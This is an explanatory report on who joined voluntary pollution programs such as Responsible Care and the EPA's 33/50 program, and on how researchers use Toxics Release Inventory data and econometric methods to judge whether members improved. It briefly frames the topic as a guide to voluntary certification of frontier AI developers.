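# Who joined voluntary environmental and chemical industry programs, whether they improved, and what this predicts for voluntary AI certification

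## What voluntary programs are and how their effects are measured

A voluntary program is a scheme that firms may join or leave and that asks for more than the law requires. In environmental policy the "more" is usually less pollution, or fewer accidents, than legal limits alone would bring about. Japan has used such arrangements since the 1960s and European countries since the early 1970s. The United States government came to them late, in 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its 33/50 program. By 2004 there were more than 50 at the federal level, according to a count by Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2004), in *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.*

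Firms that join typically get public recognition, technical help and information. In the United States they rarely get an exemption from existing rules, and those that fail to deliver usually face nothing worse than losing their membership. Governments tend to use these programs where they cannot pass a law. For example, more than a third of the American programs that Brouhle and colleagues listed dealt with global warming. Supporters see a cheap and flexible way to get cleaner factories. Critics suspect that firms promise what they would have done anyway, or promise and do nothing, and use the promise to keep regulators away. A voluntary certificate for frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) would be a program of this kind, and the same arguments for and against it would apply.

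### Three kinds of program

An industry association can write a code for its own members. The American chemical industry's association did this in 1989 with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices (King and Lenox 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*).

A government can set a target and invite firms to meet it. In its 33/50 program, the EPA asked companies to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, and let them choose how.

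A standards body can publish requirements and let outside auditors certify any firm that meets them. ISO 14001, from the International Organization for Standardization, is one such standard. It covers environmental management systems, which are the procedures a firm uses to set environmental goals and check its progress.

The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* classifies programs differently, into public programs, unilateral commitments by industry, and agreements negotiated between a government and an industry. Negotiated agreements are common in Europe but rare in the United States, so little of the American evidence concerns them. Industry codes are also rare in the United States. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* found that only about seven of the country's thousands of national trade associations had written an environmental code, and most of those represented industries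 that the public distrusted, such as chemicals, oil and forestry.

Of the three examples, only 33/50 set a numerical target. The pollution code in Responsible Care called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. ISO 14001 requires a working management system but does not specify a level of emissions. A firm could therefore comply fully with either program and pollute as much as before. Anyone who wants to know whether such a program reduced pollution has to measure the pollution rather than rely on a list of compliant members.

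### Who joins, and what joining changes

Researchers have studied two easily confused questions about these programs. The first is whether participants were cleaner or dirtier than other firms before they joined. The second is the effect of joining, which is the difference between what a participant did and what it would have done if it had not joined.

Who joins a program and whether it improves them are separate questions. A program might attract the dirtiest firms in an industry and clean them up, which would be an excellent result for the public even though its members had poor records when they joined. It might also attract firms that were already clean and certify them without changing what they did. Something like the second case may have happened in Green Lights, an EPA program that encouraged companies to install efficient lighting. Brouhle and colleagues report that 593 of its first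 2,308 participants made, sold or installed lighting products. These firms had little need to learn about efficient lighting from the EPA.

Firms decide for themselves whether to join a voluntary program, so participants differ from other firms from the start. This is called self-selection, and it is called adverse selection when worse performers are more likely to join. For example, a company whose plant has leaked twice might join an unaudited program to show its logo to neighbours. Membership can also work as a kind of insurance. King and Lenox argue that after an accident, a firm can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. This protection lasts only while outsiders cannot see how members perform, and it is presumably most valuable to the firms that will have the most accidents.

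Moral hazard occurs when a firm that has joined a program shirks the effort the program requires because nobody checks. For example, a company might sign the code, give itself top scores in the annual self-assessment, and cancel the new filter it had planned to buy. Even a firm that performed well when it joined can do this, so screening applicants does not prevent it. Preventing it requires inspecting firms after they join and penalizing those that fall short.

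Firms that stay out of a voluntary program can free ride on its members' efforts. The public judges the chemical industry as a whole, so one company's disaster harms its competitors, and a better reputation benefits every firm whether or not it helped to earn it. A small solvent maker, for example, can stay out, spend nothing, and still enjoy the milder regulation that the members' efforts have won. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, uses the term only for such outsiders. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, also apply it to participants who do not do their share.

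A voluntary program can get started despite free riding because the largest firms in an industry lose so much from a bad reputation that they may find it worth paying to improve it, even if other firms do little. King and Lenox give DuPont as an example. They also set out the case that a program can discipline its members without formal penalties because chief executives dislike being embarrassed in front of their peers, managers may come to accept a code's values as their own, and meetings spread techniques that cut both costs and pollution. Economic theory gives reasons to expect failure and the sociology of organizations gives reasons to expect success, so researchers needed data on firms inside and outside the programs to learn which happened in a particular industry.

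### The Toxics Release Inventory

Much of the American evidence comes from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), the EPA's public register of toxic releases. The TRI is especially useful because plants must report to it whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary program. Most voluntary programs collect figures only from their participants, if they collect any, and figures on participants alone cannot show what would have happened without the program.

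The EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025) sets out the current reporting rules. A plant must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and in a calendar year makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. The threshold is far lower for some especially dangerous substances, down to a tenth of a gram for dioxins. The list covers more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories, and more than 20,000 plants report each year. They file by 1 July for the previous year, and the EPA publishes the complete data in October, according to its *Basics of TRI Reporting*. The rules require plants to disclose their releases but not to reduce them.

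Plants report their own figures, many of which are estimates. A plant must use suitable measurements if it already has them. Otherwise, it may estimate using standard emission factors, the difference between a process's inputs and the product that comes out, or an engineer's judgement. A senior manager certifies that the estimates are reasonable, and the EPA runs quality checks and can fine plants that break the rules.

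Errors in reported emissions can bias a study when joining a program changes how a plant counts. A constant error, such as overstating emissions by a fifth every year, doesn't affect percentage changes. But a new environmental manager, hired because of the program, may discover unrecorded leaks, so that reported emissions rise while real ones stay the same. A firm that wants to show progress may settle on the lowest estimate it can defend. Either change would look like an effect of participation on actual emissions.

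The EPA has also changed the register over the years by adding industries, adding and removing chemicals, and changing the reporting thresholds. A plant that drops below a threshold may stop reporting even though it still pollutes. Careful studies deal with part of this problem by following only the chemicals whose reporting rules stayed constant, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* for the years from 1988.

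Pounds emitted are a poor measure of harm because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. To correct for this, researchers multiply the pounds of each chemical by a toxicity weight and add up the results to get toxicity-weighted emissions. The EPA's current weights, which its *RSEI Toxicity Weights* explains, run from 0.02 to 1.4 billion. Suppose a plant switches from emitting 10,000 pounds of a chemical with a weight of 1 to emitting 100 pounds of a chemical with a weight of 1,000. Its emissions in pounds fall by 99%, but its toxicity-weighted emissions rise tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000.

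The weights reflect only harm to human health from long exposure, and only the effect that appears at the lowest dose, regardless of its severity. They exclude damage to wildlife and sudden poisoning, so they would not capture the worst harm from the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, the disaster that did most to push the chemical industry toward Responsible Care. Where plants report only a category of chemicals, the EPA mostly assumes that they released the most toxic member of the category, which can inflate the total.

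Even well-weighted emissions are hard to interpret without knowing a plant's size and industry. A large plant emits more than a small one with the same equipment, and a pesticide plant is hard to compare with a soap plant. If mostly big companies in dirty industries join a program, participants will look worse than other firms even if they operate just as carefully. Size can also affect trends. In the study by Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, larger plants improved their TRI emissions more than smaller ones, so a program full of large plants could appear to speed up improvement even if it had no effect. Researchers therefore compare plants within the same narrow branch of industry and adjust for size, often using the number of employees.

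The number of employees is not a very good proxy for output. Output matters because a factory that makes less when demand falls also pollutes less, without having become any cleaner. Brouhle and colleagues recount that the EPA once contacted over 1,200 plants that had reported changes in their waste between 1989 and 1990, and nearly 70% attributed at least part of the change in their emissions to changes in production. Plants also report a yearly production ratio, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger concluded from their own analysis, and from talking to EPA staff, that it does not track output in practice. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

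### How self-selection can mislead in either direction

The simplest way to judge a program is to compare its participants' pollution before and after they joined. But this attributes to the program the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime, such as recessions, better technology and new laws. Comparing participants with other firms is better but can still mislead, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

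Suppose plants in a program emit 200 units each at the start and 150 a few years later, a fall of 25%. Average emissions from plants outside the program go from 100 units to 90, a fall of 10%. The program appears to have made its participants improve two and a half times as fast.

The average for the plants that stayed out, which fell from 100 to 90, combines two groups. One in six of these plants also began at 200, and these fell to 150. The rest began at 80 and fell to 78. Heavy emitters cut their pollution by a quarter whether they joined or not, perhaps because they had more cheap cuts left to make or because a new regulation applied mainly to them. The program had no effect, but it looked effective because the plants that joined were heavy emitters.

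The same error can also make a program look less effective than it is. Suppose the firms that join find pollution hard to cut because they have old equipment and few ideas, and they join to learn from others. Without the program, their plants would have stayed at 200 units of pollution each. With it, they fall to 180, so the program saves 20 units per plant. Plants outside the program also start at 200 but fall to 150, because their pollution is easier to cut. Comparing the two groups would make the program look useless or even harmful.

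| Invented plants | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heavy emitters join** | | | |
| Participants | 200 | 150 | −25% |
| All non-participants | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Non-participants that began at 200 | 200 | 150 | −25% |
| **Firms that find cuts hard join** | | | |
| Participants | 200 | 180 | −10% |
| Non-participants that began at 200 | 200 | 150 | −25% |
| The same participants, had they not joined | 200 | 200 | 0% |

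Nobody can observe how member firms would have performed had they not joined, which is why studies of the same program can disagree so sharply. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger stress that a researcher cannot know the direction of the bias in advance. A simple comparison of members with nonmembers overstates the program's effect if firms join because they were going to improve anyway, and understates it if they join because they are struggling.

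### Four ways of estimating the missing row

Researchers have used four main methods to estimate what participants would have done on their own. Each buys its answer with an assumption.

Fixed effects compare each plant with itself over time. The researcher gives every plant its own constant, which absorbs whatever about the plant does not change, such as its location or its line of business, and usually gives every year a constant as well, to absorb what hits all plants at once. The method assumes that nothing else relevant to pollution changed at a plant when its owner joined, beyond what the researcher has measured. In symbols:

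emissions of plant *i* in year *t* = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + *δP*ᵢₜ + *βX*ᵢₜ + error

Here *α*ᵢ is a constant for each plant and *λ*ₜ is a constant for each year. *P*ᵢₜ is 1 if the plant's owner participates that year and 0 otherwise, *X*ᵢₜ represents other variables the researcher has measured, and *δ* is the effect of participation. Only plants whose owners join or leave during the study provide information about *δ*, because *P* never changes for the others. If few plants switch, the estimate is imprecise, and a finding of "no significant effect" may mean only that there were too few switches to detect one.

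Difference-in-differences compares the change among participants with the change among non-participants over the same period. It assumes that without the program both groups would have changed by the same amount. Vidovic and colleagues use it to study the effect of the compulsory outside audits that Responsible Care introduced in 2005, comparing participating plants with chemical plants outside the program.

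Matching pairs each participant with a non-participant that has similar recorded traits, such as size, industry and past emissions, and compares their outcomes. It assumes that no unrecorded trait both leads firms to join and affects their pollution.

An instrumental variable affects whether a firm joins a program, but affects the firm's performance only through joining. The researcher uses only the variation in joining that the instrument explains, which works a little like a lottery that nudges some firms into the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper or more attractive for the whole company. Dow's plant in Louisiana is then more likely to end up in the program, even without local pressure there.

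For the invented plants, the estimated effect depends on the method. Where heavy emitters join, difference-in-differences on the group averages gives (150 − 200) − (90 − 100) = −40, which wrongly implies that the program cut emissions by 40 units per plant. With only two periods, fixed effects give the same wrong number, because they remove the plants' different starting levels but not their different trends. Matching compares each participant with a non-participant that also began at 200, and correctly finds no difference.

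Matching also fails when the firms that join are the ones that find cuts hard. Participants and their matches both began at 200 units, and they look alike on paper because no register records how hard it is for a plant to improve. Matching therefore implies that the program added 30 units per plant, when it actually prevented 20.

An instrument, meaning a factor that affects emissions only by changing which plants join, could recover the true effect of joining. Suppose local pressure on a sister plant elsewhere is such a factor, and 60% of plants with a sister under pressure belong to the program, against 20% of other plants. Suppose also that the plants with a sister under pressure emit 8 units less on average and are otherwise no different. The extra 40 percentage points of membership must then account for all 8 units, so joining cuts emissions by 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 units per plant.

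The estimate depends heavily on that condition. If Dow's engineers in New Jersey developed a cleaner process and sent it to Louisiana, emissions there would fall without any help from the program, but the division would still include that drop in the program's estimated effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger state that they assume no such spillover between plants, and they test the assumption by checking whether several instruments are consistent with one another. This check can detect one bad instrument among good ones, but it is much less likely to detect a flaw they all share. Several of their instruments rely on the same assumption, that what happens at one of a firm's plants doesn't affect pollution at its others.

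## Responsible Care from 1989 to 2000: the first test of an industry code

Responsible Care grew out of the chemical industry's bad reputation in the 1980s. In 1976 a plant at Seveso, Italy, released dioxin over the countryside. In 1984 about twenty tons of a lethal gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, killing at least 3,000 people and injuring some 200,000 (Cunningham 1994, *Policing Pollution*). Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, in polls that King and Lenox cite. Cunningham describes a 1990 poll in which only the tobacco industry did worse.

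No company could repair the industry's reputation alone. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes a poll that Dow Canada conducted in the early 1980s among people living at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but people farther away judged Dow by what they thought of the whole industry.

In 1979, the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page, nonbinding statement of good intentions. When it asked all its members to sign, several balked because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might treat the statement as the standard of care the company should have met. King and Lenox assume the opposite in their insurance argument, that membership would help a company defend itself. Either could be right, depending on whether the company had done what it signed. After Bhopal and a poll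 showing wide distrust of the industry, the association made the statement a condition of membership.

In 1988 the Canadians presented the idea to the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main trade association of the American industry, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*. The CMA was receptive. Moffet and colleagues cite a 1987 survey in which CMA members named the industry's public image as their biggest or second-biggest problem. The CMA's board had a Public Perception Committee, which drew up the American version. Minutes of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (1988) show that the board approved the program unanimously on 13 September 1988, after its lawyers advised that the liability risks were manageable.

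Sources give different dates for when members adopted Responsible Care. King and Lenox say October 1989, and Nash also gives 1989. But according to a Chemical Manufacturers Association document, the members voted on 30 October 1988, and the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, also gives 1988. Committees began writing the detailed codes only after the board's decision. The discrepancy matters because King and Lenox compared the years before 1990 with the years after.

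At the same meeting, the board also decided against a numerical target for reducing emissions. Companies had just filed their first reports to the TRI, and the directors expected public alarm when the EPA released the figures. They discussed a program to reduce the releases, and the chairman, Robert Forney, summed up their view that the association should "avoid industry-wide numerical goals for percentage reduction of releases", emphasize local and company goals, and perhaps handle the matter through a Responsible Care code. He also listed helping to stop a clean air bill, which would have set stricter limits, among the association's recent achievements.

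### What members had to do

A member company's chief representative had to sign the ten principles, tell employees about the commitment, and instruct managers to make good-faith efforts to follow the codes. The six codes covered community relations and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, distribution, employee health and safety, and product stewardship, which means looking after a chemical once customers have it.

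The pollution prevention code in the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Responsible Care®* lists 14 practices. Each plant must measure or estimate its wastes and releases, update this inventory at least once a year, assess the possible harm, discuss the figures with neighbours, and set goals for reducing them. A company that took these practices seriously would have had to hire people and change how it designed its plants. But the company chose its own goals, and the code stated that releases might rise in some years because of higher production or new operations.

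Every year, members sent the CMA a self-assessment, signed by the chief executive, of how far they had implemented each practice. They also reported their TRI releases, which the CMA used to compile industry trends. It could have used these figures to judge individual companies, but under the original rules it asked only that each company report continued progress. In a publication quoted by King and Lenox, the CMA told companies to "move at the pace that's right for them".

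Nash reports that the program at first had no deadline, and that for several years only a consultant hired by the association to add up the results saw how individual companies were doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline of 31 December 1999 for implementing every practice and began giving the names of laggards to one of its committees. Board members and staff then contacted those firms. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association said it had expelled no one.

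The rules did allow expulsion. If a company consistently ignored the program, association representatives were to meet its executive, and if that failed, the board could end its membership. Yet a CMA board member described the American approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. This does not fully explain the leniency, because the Canadian association did ask one member to leave for neglecting the program's public outreach requirements, according to Moffet and colleagues.

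Outside checks were optional. From 1994 a company could invite a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, to verify its management systems. The team would check that the company had a plan for transport accidents, for example, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could see it. By July 2000 only about half the members had gone through verification. So during the years King and Lenox studied, a member could do very little with almost no risk of exposure.

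### How King and Lenox measured performance

King and Lenox asked whether peer pressure, shared values and shared techniques could make up for the lack of penalties. If they could, members should have cut their emissions faster than other chemical companies. If companies instead used membership as cover, members should have improved more slowly, because membership had eased the pressure on them. King and Lenox also tested whether the whole industry improved faster after the program began, since the codes directed members to help their suppliers and customers improve, and a higher standard among members might increase the pressure on other companies.

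Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the CMA in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large companies, so they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox first added up each plant's emissions of the 246 chemicals that had stayed on the register throughout, weighting each chemical by toxicity. The weight is one divided by the number of pounds a company can spill before it must notify the authorities. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic substances and 5,000 pounds for mild ones such as isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic kind counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. These weights had a correlation of only 0.43 with a set that the EPA was then developing, and 0.13 with a scale from Purdue University. King and Lenox say that using the Purdue scale leaves their findings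 unchanged, which is reassuring given how little the two scales agree.

They then estimated, separately for every narrow branch of the industry and every year, how much a plant of a given size would normally emit:

expected emissions = *α* + *β*₁ × size + *β*₂ × size²

A plant's residual, the gap between its actual and expected emissions, shows whether it is dirtier than its peers. Suppose the equation predicts 50 weighted units for a pesticide plant with 200 employees, and the plant emits 80. Its residual is 30. King and Lenox divide the residual by the typical spread of residuals to get a standardized score, which they call relative emissions. If the spread is 20, the plant scores 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5. A company's score is the average of its plants' scores, weighted by each plant's share of the company's production. A company with three quarters of its production at a plant scoring 1 and the rest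 at a plant scoring −1 gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

A company does not score worse on this measure for making products that are dirty to produce. A second measure, sector emissions, accounts for that by recording emissions per employee in the sectors where the company operates. Earlier studies mostly added up a company's raw emissions, which mixed together what it made, how big it was and how well it ran its plants.

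The weak point in King and Lenox's analysis is its estimate of plant size. They had employee numbers for 1996 and worked backwards to 1990 using the production ratio that plants report in the TRI, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later judged not to track output. If a plant reported the wrong ratio, its estimated size for earlier years is wrong, and so are its expected emissions and its score. These errors would mostly add noise if members and non-members made them equally often, but King and Lenox do not show that the two groups did.

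### Who belonged in 1990

King and Lenox used a probit model to relate membership in 1990 to five characteristics of a firm. The model multiplies each characteristic by a coefficient, adds up the results, and uses the normal curve to turn the sum into a probability. The coefficients are hard to interpret directly, so the table below shows how the probability of membership changes when one characteristic at a time rises by one standard deviation. The starting point is a firm with an 8.6% chance of membership, which was the share of firms that belonged in 1990.

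| Characteristic | Coefficient (standard error) | One standard deviation | New chance of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative emissions | 0.237 (0.069) | 0.80 | 12% |
| Sector emissions | 0.448 (0.049) | 1.17 | 20% |
| Size (log of employees) | 0.244 (0.032) | 2.06 | 19% |
| Focus on chemicals | 0.468 (0.160) | 0.40 | 12% |
| Visibility | 1.235 (0.314) | 0.13 | 11% |

A probability of 8.6% corresponds to an index of −1.37. An increase of one standard deviation in relative emissions adds 0.237 × 0.8 = 0.19, which raises the index to −1.18 and the probability to about 12%.

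All five results are statistically significant. Visibility has by far the largest coefficient but matters least in practice, because firms vary little on this measure. King and Lenox measured it by asking business students whether they recognized a company's name or brands, and fewer than 4% of them recognized the average firm.

A firm's size and the dirtiness of its branch of the industry mattered most to whether it joined. This fits the idea that companies with the most at stake in the industry's reputation join to protect it. The evidence for adverse selection comes from relative emissions, because that measure compares a firm with others of similar size in the same business. By that measure, dirtier firms were moderately more likely to join.

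Members may have looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully or more completely than other firms. This is plausible because the pollution prevention code required every member plant to keep an inventory of its releases. They also mention that members might have needed fewer workers for the same output. If two plants make the same amount of solvent and emit the same amount of pollution, but one employs 100 people and the other 200, the equation predicts less pollution from the plant with 100 workers, so that plant scores as dirtier.

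### Belonging to an association and choosing a program

The 1990 result shows which firms belonged to the CMA, but it is much weaker evidence of which firms wanted Responsible Care. The association dates back to 1872, and companies joined it for lobbying, legal help and information long before it had an environmental code. When the members changed the bylaws, the code applied to every company that already belonged.

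Companies that already belonged to the association would have lost its other services by leaving, while staying required only a signature, an annual form and whatever effort the company decided to make. Both clean and dirty firms would therefore have had good reason to stay. The dirtier firms may also have joined years earlier for a reason unrelated to the code, for instance because they faced more environmental regulation and wanted help fighting it.

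Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide better evidence, because they knew that membership came with the code. They too had higher relative emissions than firms that stayed out, but the coefficient was 0.128, about half the 1990 figure. With a standard error of 0.066, it was at the edge of statistical significance. Even these firms were joining an association as well as a program. The CMA was recruiting at the time of the board's vote, and its treasurer told the directors that a membership drive had brought in more revenue than expected.

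Firms that left between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than non-members, with a coefficient of 0.198. If the program had mainly attracted polluters looking for cover, clean members might have left to protect their reputations. King and Lenox found no sign of this, or of dirty companies rushing to join, and concluded that the kind of firm that belonged stayed much the same. Their data therefore support the claim that an unaudited code covered firms somewhat dirtier than their peers, but only weakly support the claim that the code attracted them. Signing up for the EPA's 33/50 program, by contrast, did not also mean joining a trade association, so a company's decision to do so is better evidence about the program itself.

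### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox next looked at how much each firm's relative emissions fell from year to year between 1990 and 1996. A positive number means improvement compared with similar plants.

| Unit | Without fixed effects | With fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | −0.045 (0.014) | −0.070 (0.040) |
| Plants | −0.021 (0.008) | −0.009 (0.021) |

Each number is the difference between members' and non-members' yearly improvement, with the standard error in brackets. All four are negative, meaning that members improved more slowly, but only the two estimates without fixed effects are statistically significant. The differences are also small. Members fell behind by 0.045 a year, while firms' relative emissions typically moved up or down by about 0.4, roughly nine times as much.

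The −0.045 depends heavily on the adjustment for firms' relative emissions. The simple correlation between membership and yearly improvement was −0.004, so before any adjustment members and non-members improved at almost the same pace. But dirtier firms in this industry tended to improve faster, by 0.127 a year for each additional point of relative emissions, perhaps because they had more cheap cuts left to make or because an unusually bad year is often followed by a normal one. The study's correlations imply that members' relative emissions were about 0.22 points higher on average. Members should therefore have improved by an extra 0.127 × 0.22 ≈ 0.028 a year under the model, but they did not. That shortfall accounts for more than half of the 0.045.

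If members were in fact dirtier, the adjustment is right, and their failure to catch up is evidence against the program. If they only looked dirtier because they counted their emissions more carefully or employed fewer people, the model predicted an improvement they could not have made. King and Lenox also suggest that the slower improvement may reflect diminishing returns if members had overstated their emissions in 1990.

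Fixed effects should help with this because they remove any lasting difference in how firms count or operate, but here they also remove most of the evidence. The outcome is a rate of improvement, so each firm's constant absorbs its average rate of improvement over the period. If a company belonged in every year from 1990 to 1996 and Responsible Care made it improve faster in all of them, its constant would absorb the entire benefit, and none of it would appear in the program's estimated effect. The estimate therefore depends on the firms that joined or left, and membership grew by only 30 firms on balance.

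The fixed-effects estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.01 for firms and from −0.05 to 0.03 for plants. Firms that switched membership status did not improve much faster or slower than before, but the plant figures are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm. King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that the program slowed its members' improvement, and are more confident that it did not speed it up.

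### What changed after 1990

Relative emissions cannot show whether the whole industry improved, because they are defined so that the average within each branch is zero every year. To measure industry-wide improvement, King and Lenox used the yearly change in a firm's total toxicity-weighted emissions, divided by the average of the two years. For example, a fall from 100 to 80 counts as 20 ÷ 90 = 0.22. They compared the rate of improvement for yearly changes starting in 1987 through 1989 with the rate for those starting in 1990 or later, for both CMA members and nonmembers.

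| Estimate | Change for non-members | Change for members |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, without fixed effects | +0.108 | +0.017 |
| Firms, with fixed effects | +0.119 | +0.011 |
| Plants, without fixed effects | +0.131 | +0.057 |
| Plants, with fixed effects | +0.193 | +0.107 |

Each figure for members is the sum of the study's estimate for the whole industry after 1990 and its estimate of how members differed. In the first row, this gives 0.108 − 0.091 = 0.017. Firms outside the association sped up by about 11 percentage points a year, while members continued at nearly their old pace.

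This comparison is stronger than the previous one because every CMA company went from having no code to having one, so the fixed-effects estimates no longer depend on the few firms that joined or left. It is effectively a difference-in-differences, and the shortfall among members is statistically significant in all four versions.

The plant figures are more favorable to members than King and Lenox's summary, which says that members improved no faster than before. Members' plants did improve faster than before, but their rate of improvement rose about half as much as that of other plants. The firm estimates count each company once, whereas the plant estimates give more weight to companies that own many plants. The results may differ because large members responded more than small ones, perhaps because they cared most about the industry's reputation, but King and Lenox do not test this.

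Difference-in-differences assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the program. This is a strong assumption when comparing large companies in dirty branches with small companies in cleaner ones, and there are only three yearly changes before 1990 to check it against. The EPA's 33/50 program, launched in 1991, or anything else that affected the two groups differently in the early 1990s would also show up as an effect of Responsible Care. If the members adopted the program in October 1988, two of the three "before" changes also overlap with it. Any early improvement it caused would raise the members' baseline rate of improvement and make their later progress look worse. This bias is probably small, because the codes still had to be written.

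King and Lenox also suggest that the program may have improved non-members' performance more than members', perhaps by drawing activists' and regulators' attention to companies that had not signed up. If so, non-members are a poor guide to what would have happened without Responsible Care, because the program changed their behaviour too. Members could then have improved less than non-members even if the program reduced the industry's pollution.

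The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but American firms without the code sped up their reductions more than members did. In Canada, members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999. Moffet and colleagues report that both members and outside observers thought Responsible Care had helped to spread the cuts beyond a few leading firms. But they also list government reporting rules, another voluntary program and legal limits among the causes, and their figures include no comparison with companies outside the association. Without that comparison, an association could easily present falling emissions as proof that its code worked.

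### What emissions leave out

The six codes covered more than toxic emissions. A company might have improved its emergency plans or the way it shipped chemicals without changing its TRI figures. King and Lenox considered accidents too rare to be a good measure of a single firm's performance, so they could not test whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely, which was one of its main aims.

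Interviews with managers at 16 medium-sized member firms in 1995, described by Nash, suggest that some of the effects were in these other areas. The firms' responses ranged from merely documenting what they already did to having senior managers take charge and spend heavily on the program. Nearly all had involved employees more in relations with local communities. All 16 had begun auditing the safety of the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. These are managers' accounts of their own companies, with no nonmember firms for comparison, so they cannot show how much would have happened anyway. But it makes sense that a company would find it easier to impose standards on its suppliers and carriers than on itself.

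King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, and proposed that informed outsiders check compliance. They could not test that remedy with their data, because the only program they studied had no real penalties during those years. Their example of successful self-regulation came from a separate study of the nuclear power industry, where a federal regulator backed the industry's own inspectors. Responsible Care might have achieved little even with strict audits, because a company could pass an audit of its management practices without reducing its emissions. Researchers could test this after the association began requiring outside certification in 2005.

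## The EPA's 33/50 program, 1991 to 2012: early success and later corrections

Economists published opposite conclusions about 33/50 for more than a decade, and two studies from 2012 still disagreed. The program should have been easier to evaluate than Responsible Care, because it had a numerical target, companies did not have to join a trade association to take part, and TRI figures were available even for companies that declined.

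Eleven of the 17 target chemicals were organic compounds, mostly solvents such as toluene, and the other six were metals and cyanide compounds. American plants released 1.496 billion pounds of the 17 chemicals in 1988, including what they sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, according to EPA's final record of the program (EPA 1999). The targets of a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995 applied to this national total, so no company had to make a particular share of the cuts. Participants set their own goals and deadlines, and some made general promises without numbers.

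In March 1991 the EPA began writing to the chief executives of the 509 companies with the largest releases. It invited another 4,534 companies in July and about 2,500 more over the next three years. Of these roughly 7,500 companies, 1,287 accepted, and seven others joined without an invitation. The participants accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases. The EPA's participation rate of 13% is lower than these numbers imply because the agency also counted 2,612 eligible companies it never contacted.

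Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, point out that companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out. Participants got a certificate, some technical help, and a mention in the EPA's progress reports. The publicity can't have been worth much. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, remark that even a researcher had to make an effort to get the participants' names.

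### A target met a year early

The national total fell to 748 million pounds in 1994, half the 1988 figure, and to 672 million in 1995. The EPA credited participants with most of the decline. Their releases fell by 64% between 1988 and 1995, compared with 40% at companies that did not join. The agency also reported that releases of the 17 targeted chemicals fell by 47% from 1990 to 1995, compared with 25% for the others on the register.

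The agency could check 779 companies' pledges against their 1988 releases, and 186 of these companies fell short. Together, those 186 had promised to cut their releases by about half, but they cut them by 14%. Between 1990 and 1995, while the program was running, their releases rose slightly.

All of these pledges and targets use 1988 as their baseline, the latest year with data when the EPA designed the program, but the first invitations went out in 1991. By 1990 releases had fallen by 231 million pounds, which is 28% of the total reduction up to 1995. By the end of 1991 they had fallen by 480 million pounds, and the country was 14 million pounds short of the 1992 target. Most participants had received their invitations that summer, and few could have redesigned a production process by December.

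With 1990 as the baseline, the fall by 1995 would have been 47%, and the program would have narrowly missed its target instead of meeting it a year early. Because the baseline was 1988, companies could also count cuts they had made before the EPA invited anyone to join. The 779 companies with checkable pledges promised to cut 370 million pounds from their 1988 releases, and by 1990 they had already cut 164 million pounds, or 44% of that amount.

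Bad publicity is a likely reason for these early cuts. From 1989, the public could see each plant's releases. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes companies that featured prominently in an advertisement about big polluters and immediately promised the EPA they would improve.

Participants cut their releases faster than other companies during the program, but they had also been cutting them faster before it began. The table below converts the EPA's totals into average yearly rates.

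| | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Releases in 1988 (million pounds) | 935 | 562 |
| Releases in 1990 | 743 | 522 |
| Releases in 1995 | 338 | 335 |
| Average fall per year, 1988–90 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Average fall per year, 1990–95 | 14.6% | 8.5% |

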